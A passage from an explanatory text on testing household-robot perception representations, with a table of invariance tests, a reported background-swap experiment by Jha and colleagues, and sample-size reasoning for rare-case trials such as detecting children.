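| Upright or tipped cup | Carrying tea | Planner that compares distances | The tipped cup must be further from the goal than an upright cup in different light |
| Wet-floor sign or none | Crossing corridors quickly | Speed policy | Add only the sign; the robot must slow down |
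| Red or blue tiles | None | Every policy | Recolour only the tiles; the actions must stay the same |

The specification should include the component that will use the representation, because information that a probe can extract may still be useless to the planner. If a policy plans with a world model, the model's predictions also have to preserve that information over several steps.

Jha and colleagues ran a test like the one in the last row. They rendered the same simulated states with two different backgrounds and measured which parts of the representation changed. In two tasks, 79% and 74% of the change was in the groups meant for irrelevant facts, compared with 44% and 46% in matching parts of the original representation. They didn't run the opposite test, which would change something relevant and check that the reward-relevant groups change too. A household robot's encoder should be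 tested both ways, because an encoder that ignores everything passes the test with the tiles.

Rare cases need staged tests because ordinary driving hardly ever produces them. To show with 95% confidence that the robot overlooks fewer than one child in 1,000, engineers need about 3,000 independent trials without a miss, and the trials have to resemble the doorways, children and lighting the robot will encounter. The list will also be incomplete, but anyone who knows the house can read it and notice that the stairs are missing. They could hardly notice that by reading a loss function.
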